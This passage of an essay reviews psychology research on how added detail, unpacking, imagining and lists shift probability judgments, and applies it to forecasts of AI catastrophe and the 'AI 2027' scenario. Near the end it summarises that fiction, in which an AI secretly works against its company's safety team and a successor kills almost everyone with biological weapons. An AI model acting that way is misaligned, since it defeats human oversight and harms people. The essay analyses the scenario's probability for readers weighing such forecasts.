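In these counting studies, each person saw the bank tellers and the feminist bank tellers side by side. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky reported that the effect returned when separate groups of students estimated each number. Hertwig repeated the study in Munich and attributed the effect to the word "and". His students estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, but that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The estimate dropped to 125 when the wording was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About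 30% of those who saw the "and" version asked the experimenter whether "and" meant both or either.

The two sides then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but hard to misread as "bank tellers or feminists". He predicted that this wording would remove the effect, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

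| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | 2021 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other groups to estimate | One | None | Five | None |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second, a pattern neither had expected. Kahneman suggested that people read a description more carefully when they see it alone, whereas comparing it with other groups makes them think in stereotypes. Hertwig noted that between the second and third experiments the estimate for bank tellers fell by a third, while the estimate for the "and are" phrase hardly changed. He concluded that researchers may be able to make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to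 put on the page. However, those two experiments used students at different universities, which makes the comparison less certain.

Results were less consistent for a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. Students estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The effect was absent in the first experiment, appeared only with plain "and" in the second, and appeared with both phrases in the third. In the end, Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override representativeness.

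The last column of the table comes from the large replication in which Leung and Wong took part. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report its full results in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They copied the conditions of the second experiment, which had favoured Hertwig, but with more than twice as many people in each group. This time "and are" roughly doubled the estimate for Linda, just as "and" did.

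That is strong evidence that reading "and" as "either" doesn't explain the effect for Linda. For James, the conjunction effect didn't appear, as the estimates were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that his sketch was less convincing, since participants estimated that 36 of 100 people like James were artists, compared with 58 of 100 people like Linda who were feminists.

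The Linda problem is now so well known that a correct answer may only mean that someone has seen it before, and the same concern applies to AI models. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 trials but got a reworded version wrong in all 500. Across 30 further scenarios it was wrong 54% of the time, with no errors in eleven scenarios and only errors in nine. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in general-purpose models of that time, which solved famous puzzles but often failed easier versions of them.

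### Do the objections apply to the flood and Poland?

The forecasting questions about the flood and Poland avoid most of these objections. As Yudkowsky noted, forecasters who saw no mention of an invasion can't have taken the question to exclude one. The questions also included no personality sketch whose purpose participants might try to infer. Participants chose among percentages, and most of those who judged the Polish question were professional analysts, who presumably knew what a percentage chance was.

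The flood question is slightly less ambiguous than the Polish one because it describes an earthquake "causing a flood", without any "and". The Polish question joins the invasion and the diplomatic break with "and", so a forecaster who thought either event would count could have given a higher probability without making an error, though that would be an odd way to read the question.

The use of separate groups raises more serious doubts. Hertwig cites the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who found that people asked to rate the size of 9 gave it a higher rating than a separate group gave 221, though nobody believes that 9 is larger. People probably compare 9 with small numbers and 221 with numbers in the hundreds and thousands. Percentages have a more definite meaning than "large", but people who have no feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% may use them as a rough scale from low to high.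 If so, forecasters who read about an invasion may have compared the diplomatic break with different events than the other group did.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer showed that it can matter a lot whether people see both descriptions. They repeated the question about seven-letter words, this time asking for the number in 2,000 words of text. Separate groups estimated an average of 425 words ending in "ing" and 212 with "n" in sixth place. A group that estimated both gave averages of 282 and 457, which is the right order, although 26% of its members still broke the conjunction rule.

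This suggests that most people can follow the rule when they see both statements together, and that the forecasters might have done so too. But Tversky and Kahneman argue that separate groups are closer to everyday life, where people rarely get two statements to compare. Someone who reads a scenario about a war usually sees only that scenario. The flood and Poland results are therefore good evidence that a plausible cause can raise people's estimates, but weaker evidence that the forecasters held contradictory beliefs.

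### What would happen with a long story?

Psychologists explain the remaining errors in several ways, which lead to different predictions about a long scenario. The earlier forecaster, who put an AI catastrophe at 10% and whose six-detail story had a probability of 0.16%, is a useful test case.

If people judge by representativeness, a catastrophe scenario will seem more probable with each added detail that fits how they think companies, governments and machines behave. Tversky and Kahneman expect a strong causal link to have the same effect. The increase has no obvious stopping point, but one detail that clashes with the rest can undo it.

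If people average the parts, their estimate depends on how likely each part seems by itself, not on the order of events or the causes that connect them. A reader who gives the catastrophe 10% and each of the six details 50% would arrive at (10 + 6 × 50) / 7, or about 44%. If he gave each detail only 2%, his estimate would be about 3%.

Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo proposed in 2013 that people respond to evidential support, meaning how much the other information raises the probability of the added detail. In one of their examples, adding that a person with a degree in violin performance gives music lessons produces more errors than adding that the person owns an umbrella, although nearly everyone owns an umbrella. On this account, a detail that was almost certain anyway should add nothing to a story's appeal. Each event in a causal story makes the next one more likely, so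 each step should add to the appeal even if it is improbable by itself.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts think that people reason roughly according to probability theory but with random noise. In their model, a person recalls examples and counts those that fit, misreading each one with a small probability *d*. The average estimate of an event with true probability *P* is then

(1 − 2*d*) × *P* + *d*

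With *d* at 5%, the average estimate is 14% for the catastrophe and 5.1% for the six-detail story. The catastrophe is really 64 times as probable as the story, but it would seem less than three times as probable. However many details the forecaster added, the average estimate would never fall below 5%. The noise produces this result whether or not the story is convincing.

Individual estimates scatter around these averages, so some people would rate the story as more probable than the catastrophe. If both estimates were equally noisy, at most half of people would make this error, which is too few to explain the 85% who chose the feminist bank teller. Costello and Watts therefore allow for more noise in judgments of combinations. If *d* were 15% for the story and still 5% for the catastrophe, the average estimates would be 15.1% and 14%, so the story would seem more probable on average.

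Some researchers have instead borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory, without supposing that the brain is a quantum computer. In these models, thinking about one question changes a person's state of mind before the next, so the order of the questions matters. Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that ordinary probability models can reproduce any such results if they also let each answer change the state of mind. The conjunction fallacy therefore doesn't prove that quantum mathematics is needed to model judgment.

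The heart-attack question provides evidence against averaging as a complete explanation, because errors halved when the added detail was a different man's age. Representativeness, evidential support and noise can all explain this drop. Noise can explain it because most men who have had heart attacks are over 55, so the true probabilities of the two original statements are close together and easy to put in the wrong order. But noise and averaging can explain the errors that remained when the detail was irrelevant more easily than representativeness and evidential support can.

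Replacing the forecaster's six details with almost certain facts unrelated to the catastrophe, such as rain in London that year, would help to distinguish between the explanations. Averaging predicts that the new story would seem far more probable than the catastrophe alone, while representativeness and evidential support predict little or no increase. Noise predicts an increase only if longer descriptions are harder to judge.

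## When does added detail raise a probability judgment, and when does it lower it?

In the studies of Linda, the flood and Poland, the extra detail changed the event that people judged. Estimates can also change when the event stays the same and people only picture it, explain it or read a list of ways it could happen. None of these exercises changes the event's true probability, but some raise the estimate and others lower it, and psychologists can partly predict which.

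### Picturing a President Carter

Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Imagining a victory gives no information about the voters, so the two groups should have agreed on average. Because every student imagined one of the two outcomes, the comparison doesn't show whether imagining a Carter victory raised estimates of his chances or imagining a Ford victory lowered them.

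Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, supposedly because people create causal connections as they explain. Carroll suspected that explaining had this effect only because it made the event easier to imagine. He had some of the students explain the victory as well as imagine it, and their forecasts were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

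He found a similar effect with 93 students who imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match held after the season. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Perhaps this is because an invitation is a single scene, which is easier to picture than a record made up of many games.

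Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), describe experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. The subscriptions are weaker evidence about probability judgments, since imagining the enjoyment may have made people want cable television without making them think they were more likely to get it.

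One explanation for these results is availability, since an event comes to mind more easily once people have imagined it. Availability may also explain why students thought seven-letter words ending in "ing" were more common than those with "n" in sixth place. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list such words, the students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" in sixth place.

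The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed another explanation in a review of the imagination and explanation studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. They frame the problem around that one possibility, weigh the evidence in its light and search for information that bears on it. They neglect the alternatives and become more confident in the possibility they assumed. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it, even if they don't picture it vividly. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) go further and say that merely specifying a future event leads people to see it as more likely.

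A long scenario seems well suited to produce this effect. Many scenarios describe the future as if it had already happened, and to follow the plot, a reader has to accept each event before reading the next. He may spend an hour assuming the story is true without ever assuming it is false. However, nobody in these experiments read anything that long, and the students in Carroll's study had to do the imagining themselves.

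### When the picture won't come

Sherman and his colleagues tested what happens when people try to imagine an event and find it difficult. They told students about a disease supposedly spreading on their campus. For some students the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy. For others they were harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Some students in each group imagined having the disease, and others only read about it.

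Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and students who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to. Trying to imagine the difficult symptoms seems to have lowered the estimate. This can't be because an inflamed liver sounds rarer than a headache, since both groups in that comparison had read about the liver.

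So asking an audience to imagine an unfamiliar danger could make it seem less likely than only naming it would. Difficulty in picturing something new is a poor guide to its probability. A person can easily picture a headache because he has had one, which is some evidence that he will have another. But as far as he knows, he has never had an inflamed liver, so he wouldn't know what one feels like even if the disease were common.

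A long description can also make an event harder to think about. Across six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that spelling out the details of an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of those details easily. The longer description reminded them of nothing new, and they took the added difficulty as a sign that the event was less likely. On this account, the same list can raise the estimate by bringing forgotten possibilities to mind and lower it by making the description harder to process. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the reader had already thought of.

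### Close is not the same as likely

Researchers can now make a scenario much more vivid by setting it in the reader's own life. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. The system collects details about a person's circumstances, generates an account of how the event might begin and affect them, and then suggests short continuations as they type. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

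Some participants instead read a story experts had written on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.36 means about 64% of people who wrote a personal story would score above the average reader of the expert story.

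| Advantage of the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed people's views on policy much more for satellites than for science funding. Some of that difference may be due to measurement. The science study used only two policy questions, and Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to seven sliders for the satellite study, partly because answers to the two questions had moved so little. Americans may also have firmer opinions about science funding. In the science study, people who already knew the subject well barely changed their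 views.

Closeness here means how near a risk feels to one's own life, not how probable it is. A commuter who writes about a day without satellite navigation may realise that an attack would disrupt her life more than she had thought. She could then reasonably support more spending on satellite security even if her estimate of an attack's probability hasn't changed, because the case for preventing something depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is.

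How close an event feels and how likely it seems are hard to separate, because psychologists who study "psychological distance" usually count unlikelihood as one form of it, along with distance in time, space and social connection. A closeness score therefore doesn't show whether people revised a probability. To find out whether a vivid scenario has made readers overestimate a risk, researchers have to ask them for the probability, ideally before and after reading, and ask separately how bad the event would be.

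### Support theory

Another way to add detail is to list the specific ways an event can happen, which is called unpacking. "Death from homicide" and "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" refer to the same deaths, so they have the same probability. Yet Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky found in 1997 that people give the longer description a higher probability.

Tversky and Koehler had by then published a theory that predicts this, in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. When someone judges how likely a hypothesis H is, as opposed to an alternative A, the answer depends on their relative support:

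judged P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s(H) is the support for the hypothesis and s(A) the support for the alternative. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of the two affects the answer.

Suppose a woman is asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050. She can think only of a system that escapes human control, so "catastrophe" has a support of 2, while "no catastrophe" has 18. Her answer is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. Then she sees a version of the question that mentions terrorists who use AI to make a weapon, a small group that uses it to seize power, and any other route. These bring more evidence to mind, and the support for "catastrophe" rises to 6. Her answer becomes 6 / (6 + 18), or 25%, although she has learned no new facts.

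A different questioner might unpack the alternative by mentioning that regulators might step in, engineers might solve the safety problems, or progress might stall. If this raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 18 to 38, her answer falls to 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler predicted and found that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. Thirty-two men with experience in planning searches also showed the effect when they judged a fictional case of a missing person. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he was outside it than those who unpacked the possibility that he was still inside.

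Unpacking might raise support by reminding people of something they had overlooked, or by making them pay more attention to possibilities they already knew about. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked some people how likely it was that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and others how likely it was to end in either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury. The second group gave a higher median answer, perhaps because the first had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

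Support theory also explains how someone's probability judgments can each seem sensible but add up to more than 100%. This can't happen with only two possibilities, because the formula divides the same total between them, but it can with three or more. Suppose three people apply for a job, and each has a support of 2 when considered by name. Any two of them grouped as "somebody else" have a support of only 3, rather than 4, since neither comes to mind as clearly. Each applicant's chance then seems to be 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%, and the three chances add up to 120%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, because the judged probability of a whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts.

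Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, and when the evidence is compatible with several of the hypotheses. If all three applicants for a job receive glowing references, each can seem more likely to get it, although only one can. Similarly, a report that a company has built a much more capable AI system is compatible with stories about terrorists, a coup and an escape. A reader who considers these stories one at a time may raise his estimate of each by more than the news justifies.

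The 1994 theory assumed that once a question lists the possibilities, their support simply adds up. Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption:

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

The left side means that "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" has at least as much support as "homicide". The right side means that the two kinds of homicide may have even more support in total when people judge them separately. Someone who reads about both in one question may merge them back into "homicide", or may estimate one and adjust too little for the other. A pollster could thus get three different numbers for the same catastrophe, probably the lowest by asking about it in general terms and the highest by asking about each route separately and adding the answers.

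The theory describes how people judge probability but doesn't determine which of these estimates is best. As with the forecasts about Poland, the higher estimate may be better if the general question led people to overlook a way the event could happen.

### Tarantulas, horses and other pets

Rottenstreich and Tversky expected a list to raise estimates in three of their problems and found that it did so in two. Other psychologists have since found lists that lower them. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. One group estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets. A second group was asked about "tarantulas or some other types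 of pets", and a third about "horses or some other types of pets".

A girl like Sarah could easily hate tarantulas, but she is unlikely to hate horses. Across the problems, estimates averaged 56.2 out of 100 for the general description, 57.3 when it named a typical example and 44.6 when it named an untypical one. The untypical examples lowered the average by more than 11 points, even though all three versions describe the same event. Naming horses, for instance, doesn't rule out the other pets that Sarah might hate.

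Two other groups spent a minute memorising a list of words that included either "tarantulas" or "horses" and then answered the general question. Their averages were almost identical, at 55.1 and 55.0. Having horses in mind therefore made no difference unless the question mentioned them. This counts against a simple version of availability, in which people use whatever examples they remember. The effect of the untypical examples was more consistent across students than across the seven problems in the analysis, so its size probably depends a good deal on the example.

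In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that adding typical examples to a description had no effect on probability estimates, while adding untypical ones lowered them. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". The researchers suggest that people interpret descriptions narrowly. On this account, someone who reads "a disease" thinks of typical fatal diseases, such as cancer and heart disease. Someone who reads the list thinks mainly of the listed diseases instead and gives little weight to "any other disease".

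On this view, an untypical example can also raise the estimate if there is more evidence for it than for the examples it displaces, and Sloman and colleagues confirmed this as well. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants in which the variety of the examples also mattered. For one question, participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. They gave higher estimates when the question named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki than when it named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, although both versions ended with "or some other European city". The second list may confine people's thoughts to Eastern Europe. In a pilot study, estimates for a version with no examples fell between the two.

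These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people add up the support for each possibility, and averaging fits them better. In another problem about Linda, people judged it more likely that she was a journalist than that she was "a journalist or a realtor". This is the reverse of the conjunction fallacy, because "A or B" can never be less probable than A. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that such errors are very common, and that people don't make them by reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". The pattern of errors was consistent with averaging. A person who averages will overrate "bank teller and feminist" and underrate "journalist or realtor", because an average falls between the probabilities of the two parts, while the correct answer is at most the lower one for "and" and at least the higher one for "or".

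Someone who lists routes to an AI catastrophe can weaken her case by including an implausible one. A list of cyberattacks, engineered viruses and a far-fetched third danger should get at least as high a total probability as the first two alone. But if readers average the probabilities of the dangers, the third will lower their estimate.

### Putting a number on each cause

Lists of causes often include probabilities, which have their own effect on judgments. In the first experiment of *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told all participants that each person had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. Another read the names of seven kinds that could transmit the infection. A third read the same seven names, each with a probability, such as 8%, that together added up to 58%. All participants then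 used a slider without numbers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100, to rate how likely people were to catch the infection.

| What people read, besides the total of 58% | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its own probability | 47.9 |

Naming the causes raised the rating, as support theory predicts, and also listing their probabilities lowered it to well below where it started. People could see the correct total throughout. The ratings are impressions, not percentage estimates, so a rating of 47.9 doesn't mean anyone believed the chance was 47.9%. But the differences between the groups show that the format affected how likely the infection seemed.

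Adding a single small cause can be enough to lower a probability judgment. When participants read that a medicine gave headaches to 70% of people through one protein, their average rating was 7.5 out of 10. Other participants read that it also gave headaches to another 0.001% through a second protein, and their average was 6.9, although the risk was very slightly higher. The effect also occurs with larger figures, as people gave lower ratings to an 86% risk of an allergic reaction when it was split into 46% from one pollen and 40% from another.

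Karmarkar and Kupor think that each low figure makes people consider why the outcome might not happen, and that they combine these thoughts in a way more like averaging than adding. Their experiment on whether turmeric affects the immune system ruled out some other explanations. Participants had to confirm that one protein was enough to produce the effect, so they can't have believed that all the causes had to occur together. And the rating fell whether turmeric harmed or strengthened the immune system, so people weren't just trying to dismiss bad news.

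A forecaster might give each of five routes to catastrophe a 3% chance, as in the earlier example. If she publishes all five figures, readers can check her work, but the risk may seem smaller than if she had published only the total. If she names the routes without the figures, the risk may seem larger. She can at least print the total prominently, although participants in these experiments also saw the total and that didn't prevent the effect.

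### What a list leaves out

A list can also mislead by leaving things out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault trees* (1978). Engineers use fault trees to analyse complex systems. The failure is at the top, and branches lead to its possible causes. The researchers drew one for a car that won't start. Its main branches included a weak battery, vandalism, and defects in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, with a last branch for "all other problems".

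Researchers showed experienced mechanics a tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of 100 such failures belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. The causes on those branches still existed, so this group should have moved all of the missing cases to "all other problems". That category grew by only about half as much as it should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

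In figures made up for illustration, mechanics who see the full tree assign 36 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems". Mechanics whose tree omits those three branches should assign 44 cases to "all other problems", but they assign only about 26. They assign the other 18 to the branches they can see, and so overestimate how many cases those branches account for.

The failure could have had causes other than forgetfulness. People may not have known whether a fault belonged under "all other" or under a branch still on the page, or they may have trusted the researchers to list everything. Russo and Kolzow tested these possibilities in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, since people mostly fail to think of faults they can't see, and that uncertainty about the categories can add to the problem.

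Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree as a whole, or below some of its branches, had only small effects. The way a list is divided may therefore matter more than how much detail each item has. If an author splits the misuse of AI into four dangers and leaves loss of control as one, readers may worry more about misuse than they would if the author had split loss of control instead.

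The catch-all category is especially hard to judge for AI catastrophe. Mechanics know from experience most of the ways a car can fail to start, and they still gave too little weight to the ones left out. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A forecaster who writes three detailed scenarios and then adds "or something else" will probably give that last category too little weight, even if, like Barak, she believes that a mess with no single cause is the most likely way for things to go wrong.

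### Long chains and many routes

Maya Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles, which she published in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), suggests that people overrate chains of likely steps and underrate events with many unlikely routes. The error can even reverse the order of two risks. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success given the steps before them, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is

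1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The disaster is slightly more likely to happen than the ten-step plan is to succeed, but someone whose estimates stay close to 90% and 5% could easily believe that the plan's success is much more likely.

People seem to overestimate the probability of a chain of events however they reason about it. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested repeated events and unique ones, with and without causal links between them, and let people answer in percentages or in chances. People used different strategies in different situations, and every strategy led to overestimates.

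Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that as people gained experience with individual events, their estimates for combinations of those events followed the true values more closely but remained too high. Giving people a memory aid for the separate probabilities reduced the overestimation. This is a reason to write the probabilities down, although doing so doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

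If people normally underestimate the probability of an event that can happen in many unlikely ways, as Bar-Hillel's result suggests, then unpacking the event into a list of those ways may correct their mistake by raising their estimate. The woman who went from 10% to 25% after reading about more routes to catastrophe may have started too low, but nothing about the process ensures that 25% is right.

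### Experts who imagined too many futures

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of forecasts by political and economic experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which the experts worked through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. Scenario planners recommend such exercises to open people's minds. After considering many branching possibilities in detail, the experts gave the possible futures probabilities that added up to more than one, although only one of those futures could happen.

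This is the problem of the three job applicants on a larger scale. An expert who thinks hard about the break-up of Canada finds reasons why it could happen, then does the same for other possible futures. Each becomes more believable while she is considering it. Unless she compares them, she has no reason to notice that she has counted the same probability several times.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who know one big idea and apply it everywhere, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they were more prone to this error. Hedgehogs tend to reject scenarios that conflict with their big idea, whereas foxes can see how almost any scenario might come about. This helps foxes avoid overconfidence in a single future but leads them to judge many futures too likely.

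If someone assigns a 30% probability to each of five mutually exclusive futures, the total is 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 lowers it to 20% and makes the numbers consistent, but the results are correct only if the exercise inflated all five in the same proportion. A future that was easy to imagine has probably gained more than the others and should be reduced more. A reader who has considered only one scenario can't make this correction at all.

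### Which way does a detail push?

A detail can narrow an event, list its possible causes or make it easier to picture, and a long scenario usually does all three. The table shows how each of these usually affects the probability judgment. The last column shows what should happen to the estimate if the reader has learned nothing new about the world.

| Kind of detail | What usually happens to the estimate | What should happen |
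|---|---|---|
| A further event or trait that fits ("and") | Rises, or falls too little | Falls, unless the addition was certain |
| A further event or trait that clashes ("and") | Falls | Falls |
| An image of the event that comes easily | Rises | Stays the same |
| An image that people struggle to form | Falls | Stays the same |
| A list of causes that people had forgotten ("or") | Rises | Stays the same, or rises if the first estimate had ignored them |
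| A list of typical causes they already had in mind ("or") | Stays about the same, and sometimes falls | Stays the same |
| A list of untypical causes with little evidence for them ("or") | Falls | Stays the same |
| A small probability beside each cause | Falls | Stays the same if the total does |
| A detailed list of reasons why the event might not happen | Falls | Stays the same, or falls if the first estimate had ignored them |

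## Have detailed AI scenarios misled their audiences?

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often accuse those who fear one of exploiting the conjunction effect. Yudkowsky, who fears one more than most people do, made the same complaint about futurists in general in 2007. In *Burdensome Details*, he reasons that if added detail makes a forecast more convincing, "we might find futurists spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". He also expects some audiences to accept many unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong.

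Yudkowsky once met a man who had been captivated by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. Yudkowsky told him about the experiment with Poland. When the man asked how it was relevant, Yudkowsky answered that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for that particular one. Until then, the man had treated the black holes and the civilisations as support for the theory, but they were further claims that could be false.

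Evidence that two widely discussed AI scenarios misled their audiences consists mainly of newspaper articles for one and share prices for the other. Readers' own probability estimates would be much more direct evidence.

### How likely was "AI 2027"?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month as it uses AI to speed up AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By September the company has an AI that outperforms human researchers, and its safety team finds signs that this AI is working against them. The story splits when a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in mid-2030 a successor of that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

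In their first footnote, the team say that their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, are "somewhat longer" than the date in the story, which shows "something like our mode". The mode is the single most likely date in a forecast, while the median is the date that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after.

The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher probability. Her median is 2030, because that is when the running total passes 50%. She can call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is a 77% chance that AGI will take longer.

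Two people connected to the project published their actual estimates alongside the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in 2027. They also asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for their estimates.

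| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance at each end, so the FutureSearch forecasters gave only about a 10% chance that the predicted event would happen by the story's date. Lifland and Jurkovic's main chart also excludes delays from war, pandemics, deliberate slowdowns or serious supply problems.

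When the story came out, its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for AGI itself, and Lifland had a median of 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story in a livelier style, said in *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he and the remaining team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of the probability lies with slower ones.

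All of these figures are about dates, and none is the probability of the whole story, which also needs the theft, a leak to the *New York Times*, the committee and a sham peace deal between the American and Chinese AIs. The team had little confidence in the later events. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that their four-hour role-playing exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". From that starting point, some groups of players end up with an AI that follows human intentions, some with one that doesn't, and a few with a world war. Marcus's near-zero probability for the combined steps is compatible with everything the team published about their confidence.

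They also bet money on their views. In a post about reactions to the story, the AI Futures Project reports betting a sceptic, Diego Basch, $100 at even odds that a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. That bet is favourable only if the chance is above 50%, and Lifland's own median is later. In a second bet, the project wins $800 if the story proves as accurate by April 2028 as a well-regarded scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and loses $100 if it doesn't. The project needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even. Both sums are small, so the publicity may have mattered more than the odds.

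### Making a forecast feel plausible

The AI 2027 team understood the conjunction rule. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working through even if each is unlikely. He and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail.

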